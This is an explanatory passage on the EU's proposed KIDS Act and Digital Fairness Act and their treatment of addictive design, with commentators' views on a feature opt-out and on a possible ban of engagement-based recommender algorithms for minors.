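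The European Commission proposed two more laws in autumn 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. They are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions (Fernandes and Palumbo, *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, 2026). Neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when the Commission published it on 11 November, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

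Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the Act would add an off switch for addictive features. That would help people who use the switch, but wouldn't by itself change what a company trains its recommender to do for everyone else. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, similarly argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the whole proposal leaves too much responsibility with users.

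According to Digital Fairness Act Newsletter's *European Parliament Adopts Protection of Minors Online Report*, the Parliament had earlier called for a ban on engagement-based recommender algorithms for minors, in a text with no legislative force. Such a ban would come closer to limiting the objective itself, but it would need to define "engagement-based" carefully, since Facebook Reels already ranks videos by a mixture of predicted survey answers and predicted engagement.
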